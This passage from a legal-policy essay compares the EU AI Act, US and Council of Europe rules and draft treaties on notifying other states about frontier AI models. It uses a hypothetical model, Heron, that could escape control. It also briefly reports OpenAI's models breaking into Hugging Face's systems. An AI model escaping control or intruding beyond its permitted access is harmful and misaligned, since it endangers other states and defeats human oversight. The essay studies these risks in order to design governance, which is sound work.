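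The usual reply is that general rules apply to new technology without separate practice on each invention. This is persuasive for the duty to prevent harm. Corfu Channel had nothing to do with the environment, and a state that floods its neighbour has no defence in the novelty of the software involved. The reply is much less persuasive for detailed procedures, because a general duty of care does not imply a six-month wait before a model's release.

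The sceptics are therefore probably right that the US need not notify other governments of every release. Their case is weaker if US officials have good evidence that a particular model could escape and cause a physical disaster abroad, because it would then be hard to justify requiring an assessment for a paper mill but not for the model. Their case is weakest when a government knows of a specific danger that another state could still avert. If US officials had known in August about the open flaw in Medicare's portal, they should have told Australia, whatever the status of the 2001 articles.

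## Proposals for notice and assessment of frontier AI

Current international law probably does not oblige the US to notify other governments of every new AI model, so a firm duty to do so would have to come from new rules. Some governments already require AI companies to report their most capable models, but the reports go only to the company's own government or to one whose market the company wants to enter. Researchers have drafted treaties that would involve other states. Most of these drafts would give an international body the power to stop a model, rather than provide for consultation between states.

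### Notice under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on the amount of computation used in training to identify general-purpose models that could pose a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, matches the most advanced models and could pose such a risk.

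Suppose the company behind Heron trains it for 100 days on 100,000 chips, each of which can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40 per cent of the time. Training then takes about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Heron passes the EU threshold on the third day.

*Article 52*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, and the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before they start, so the notice can fall due before Heron exists. But the company does not have to wait for a reply. The technology news site The Decoder reported that an early draft of the Act's accompanying code of practice would have required notice two weeks before training began.

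The first notice contains little more than an estimate of the computing power and an explanation of how the company calculated it. A later report is more useful. Companies that sign the code must send the Commission's AI Office this report on the model, its risks and its safeguards before they put the model on the EU market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They must also go through the code's risk management process before a significant update, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

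The company can argue that Heron is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it falls below the threshold or nobody reported it. It publishes a list of the designated and notified models, subject to trade secret protection, so a government outside the EU can at least learn that Heron is on it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Like import consent, these powers cover only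 the EU's own market.

The rules have gaps both before and after a model's release. They apply to companies that put a model on the EU market, so they probably would not cover a version that the company used only in its American offices, although that version could still escape. They cover Heron Open, since free release does not exempt a model with systemic risk. But the Brazilian firm that removes its safeguards probably has no duties under them, because someone who modifies a model normally counts as its provider only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Heron that would be about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, far more than removing safeguards requires.

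Notice to the Commission also does not guarantee that it will hear about accidents. According to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

### American and Council of Europe rules

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling US agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Developers would give the government up to 30 days' access before release, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). Officials can learn much more from testing Heron themselves than from an estimate of its computing power. But a company may decline, and the order rejects mandatory licensing.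 The government nevertheless restricted releases by OpenAI and Anthropic that month.

GCSP finds similar rules elsewhere. South Korea and China single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, and New York requires them to do so within about 72 hours. These rules help a government learn what companies in its jurisdiction are doing, but none requires it to tell other governments. California could therefore receive a prompt report of something like the Medicare breach and not pass it on.

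The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty between states and therefore comes closer to the duties in this area of law. Its members must manage risks to human rights, exchange information as appropriate and, where appropriate, require tests before a system's first use. They must also report periodically to a conference of all members.

However, the convention does not specify which models require notice or when it must be given, and it gives no member a right to object. It exempts national security activities and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. Heron's training would therefore usually fall outside it, unless the tests could interfere with people's rights, for instance if Heron had access to real hospitals' computers.

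### The draft treaty with a training ban

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. The book's website includes a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. They offer it as an illustration and call many of its numbers guesses.

*Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report to a new international agency before training starts. The report must include all the training code and an estimate of the computing power, and agency staff must get supervised access to the data. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run is approved. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, though states can appeal against excessive delay. During training, the agency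 can monitor the run, demand copies of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

Heron would exceed the limit within seven hours, so the US could never lawfully give notice of it. The procedure would not even have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which The Decoder believes used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Notice under this procedure would mainly help to enforce the ban.

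The draft would also have the agency monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s, busy 40 per cent of the time, would need about 18 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP but five years to reach the threshold for the ban. A small laboratory could therefore fail to report a run without anyone noticing, but it could not easily train a forbidden model.

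The agency's staff answer to a council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The council takes most decisions by majority, so no single government can block them. This avoids the problem that worried the Lac Lanoux arbitrators, that one neighbour could oppose an activity arbitrarily. But other governments would not normally hear of a declared training run, because the agency shares the details only if it finds a violation. Kenya, for example, could not comment on a run in Texas, even though the run might put Kenyans at risk.

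### Treaties that set conditions

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let frontier training continue unless tests revealed a serious danger. Government AI safety institutes would test models above a compute threshold at intervals during development, and accredited private auditors could check the company's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused.

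It is unclear which institute would make that judgment. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. The American institute would then test Heron, and the other institutes would rely on its findings. Unless foreign experts could join the tests, this would repeat the weakness of the pulp mills case, in which Uruguay decided what to study.

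Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, prefer a framework convention, a broad treaty whose members add detailed agreements called protocols later. Their protocol on safety would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- negligible risk, with no common global restrictions
- manageable risk, where developers and users need a licence based on global standards
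- tolerable risk, where only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system
- unacceptable risk, where nobody may build it until better safeguards exist

If experts disagreed about a system, regulators would rely on the most cautious reasonable estimate. For Heron, that would be the highest estimate, a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophic escape each year. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention that nuclear regulators typically want the chance of severe core damage in a plant to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Heron's figure is 100 times that limit, for a much worse accident, so regulators would very likely prohibit it. Under the 2001 articles, by contrast, the US would weigh the whole range of estimates against Heron's benefits and decide for itself.

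Framework conventions can be slow. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, point out that the Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the UN climate convention it supplemented. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, however, followed its parent convention by only four months. They recommend a hybrid that would contain firm duties from the start where states already agree, name the protocols still to come and set deadlines for negotiating them. Villalobos and Maas do not design a notice procedure, but notice would be a good candidate for the initial duties, since a government can give notice without accepting anyone else's view of the risk.

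### The Geneva proposals

In Geneva in July 2026, several organisations launched a proposal for a global compact on extreme AI risks. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, builds on it with a three-layer plan. A narrow binding agreement would cover loss of control over AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. States would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports, and would regulate everything else as they wished.

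The binding agreement would follow the example of banking regulation. After the 2008 crisis, governments agreed on common standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system and left the rest to national regulators. The agreement would similarly apply only to AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also showed abilities well beyond those of earlier models.

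Even this narrow list is not quite settled, since GCSP includes large-scale persuasion among the risks that governments agree on, while Stauffacher leaves it out of the binding layer. The plan mainly decides which models to discuss, and does not specify what a state would have to disclose about a covered model, or to whom.

| | Trigger | Who is told | What they receive | Wait | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
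| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | European Commission | Compute estimate, then a risk report under the code | None | The Commission, for the EU market |
| US framework | Advanced models, if the company agrees | US government | Access to the model | Up to 30 days | The company |
| Council of Europe convention | Significant effects on rights or democracy | Other members, "as appropriate" | Useful information | None | Each state |
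| Draft treaty with a ban | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | New agency | Code, compute estimate and access to data | 30 days, which the agency can extend | The agency |
| Conditional treaty | A threshold the institutes would set | AI safety institutes | Access for tests | A pause if the risk is unacceptable | The institutes, with states enforcing |
| Four-tier protocol | Assessed risk | Licensing bodies and an international agency | Safety evaluations | Until licensed, for the second tier | National licensing bodies or an international council |
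| Geneva plan | At least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, plus ability | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### Consultation or a veto

None of these texts copies the consultation between states in the 2001 articles. The Council of Europe convention contains a loose version of their exchange of information. The draft treaty, the conditional treaty and the four-tier protocol even provide for a veto, but they give it to an international body instead of to each affected state.

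A collective veto makes sense for a risk of extinction. Letting the US weigh its companies' income against everyone's survival would be a poor way to decide, and the usual worry about a hostile neighbour is weaker when many governments must agree. But many possible accidents are smaller. If Heron could cut off a city's water but could not threaten humanity, a ban might be excessive, but under the present rules the city's government would not be told of the risk.

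A simple duty to notify and consult would suit such cases. It would also be easier to negotiate, because the US and China would keep the final decision. The US could notify other governments before a large training run and again, with its test results, before release. It would then wait 30 days, answer serious objections in writing and decide whether to proceed. This would give other governments time to repair their systems or ask for limits on what Heron may do, although it would not stop a determined government.

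### Compute as a weakening measure

The choice of threshold matters a great deal. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. Heron, with its 100,000 chips, would pass them at very different times.

| Threshold | Where it appears | When Heron passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | The lowest treaty proposal | After 25 seconds |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The draft treaty's ban | Within seven hours |
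| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | On the third day |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | South Korea; lower end of the Geneva range | On the 29th day |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Upper end of the Geneva range | Never |

Critics object that computing power is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, then after four years a company could train a model as capable as Heron with about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. Companies can also improve a model after its main training run, and people can increasingly run capable models on their own devices, outside the large data centres that regulators can find.

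Regulators can lower the threshold over time, and some researchers want them to review it every couple of months. But a lower threshold also covers more models that are harmless. The EU's power to designate a model below the threshold is a better safeguard, provided the Commission learns of the model.

Compute remains useful because a company knows how much it will use before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only after the model is at least partly trained. It would therefore make sense for compute to trigger the first notice and test results the second. The Geneva plan instead requires both high compute and exceptional ability. Nobody could be sure before training that the agreement applied, and it would not cover a model with dangerous abilities that was trained with little compute.

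Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well, for example, without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. This is a good reason not to ban a model because of one test result, but it matters less for notice, because an unnecessary notice does much less harm than an unnecessary ban.

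### Secrecy and delay

Companies and governments will object that notice helps their rivals. This objection is strong against the draft treaty's requirement to provide all the training code, since a leak from the agency could give competitors a company's main secrets. But affected states need to know only what Heron can do, how the company tested it and what limits apply, and a neutral group of experts could check the details in confidence. Some risk remains, because China would learn from even a short notice that an American company was about to train an unusually large model.

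Delay could also cause signatories to fall behind states that need not wait. The treaty proposals try to prevent this by penalizing states that stay out. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes denying advanced AI chips to states outside the treaty. Another proposal, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would have certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

These measures would work against a small country that depends on imported chips, but much less well against the US or China. A treaty without both of them would mostly slow its own members. Requiring notice without a waiting period would largely avoid this problem, but would give affected states less time to react. A 30-day wait that overlaps with the company's final tests seems a reasonable compromise, since it need not delay release if the company sends the notice on time.

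Punishment is also a poor way to attract countries that have no frontier AI to give up. Stauffacher cites a UN finding that 118 countries belong to none of the main international initiatives on AI. He proposes offering them access to computing power and open models in return for accepting the rules, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. He also warns that many developing countries think the nuclear promise was poorly kept.

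### Who should receive the notices

Many governments could not assess a notice about Heron. Most developing countries have no specialised AI regulator, according to Stauffacher, and a small ministry would struggle to find a mistake in a company's hacking tests within 30 days. This is a good argument for sending notices to a common body, but hardly for sending none, because a government that cannot judge the tests can still warn its hospitals and waterworks.

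The AI safety institutes have the most relevant expertise, but they belong to a small group of mostly rich countries. Scholefield and colleagues suggest regional institutes for states without their own. A new international agency would have more authority but would take years to create. The UN's scientific panel on AI is more representative, but its job is to assess research and it is not set up to protect a company's secrets.

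The best arrangement would probably be for the state of origin to send the full assessment to a small group of experts from several institutes, including some experts chosen by states that have no institute, and to post a short summary for every government, as states do through the clearing house under the high seas agreement. The experts would publish their opinion on the risk without the confidential details, and any state could send objections to the state of origin. Governments could start with voluntary notices while they negotiated a treaty.

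### Diplomacy in December 2026

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025, together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. It scheduled the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's 40 members are supposed to inform governments without telling them what to do, and both bodies are limited to non-military AI. Neither can require a state to give notice or halt a training run. Stauffacher proposes that the panel review the compute threshold and that governments use the Dialogue to negotiate the binding agreement.

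Britain is seeking a global AI agreement through a smaller forum, the G20 group of large economies. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker the deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named it the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors.

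The second and third aims could become duties of notice and assessment, but so far they apply to developers and do not require one government to inform another. They also include no threshold, waiting period or right to object. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This would help governments that cannot test models themselves, but they would then depend on Britain's judgment.

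Britain wants international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for agreement delays the company reports that Britain could share with other governments. Britain could pass a law now that requires companies to report to its own institute, and add a duty to share those reports later.

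Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico, says the plan has a tight timetable and must overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the US and China. GCSP reports that in May the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Extending such a protocol to warnings about dangerous models would be a modest step, and it would cover the two countries whose companies matter most.
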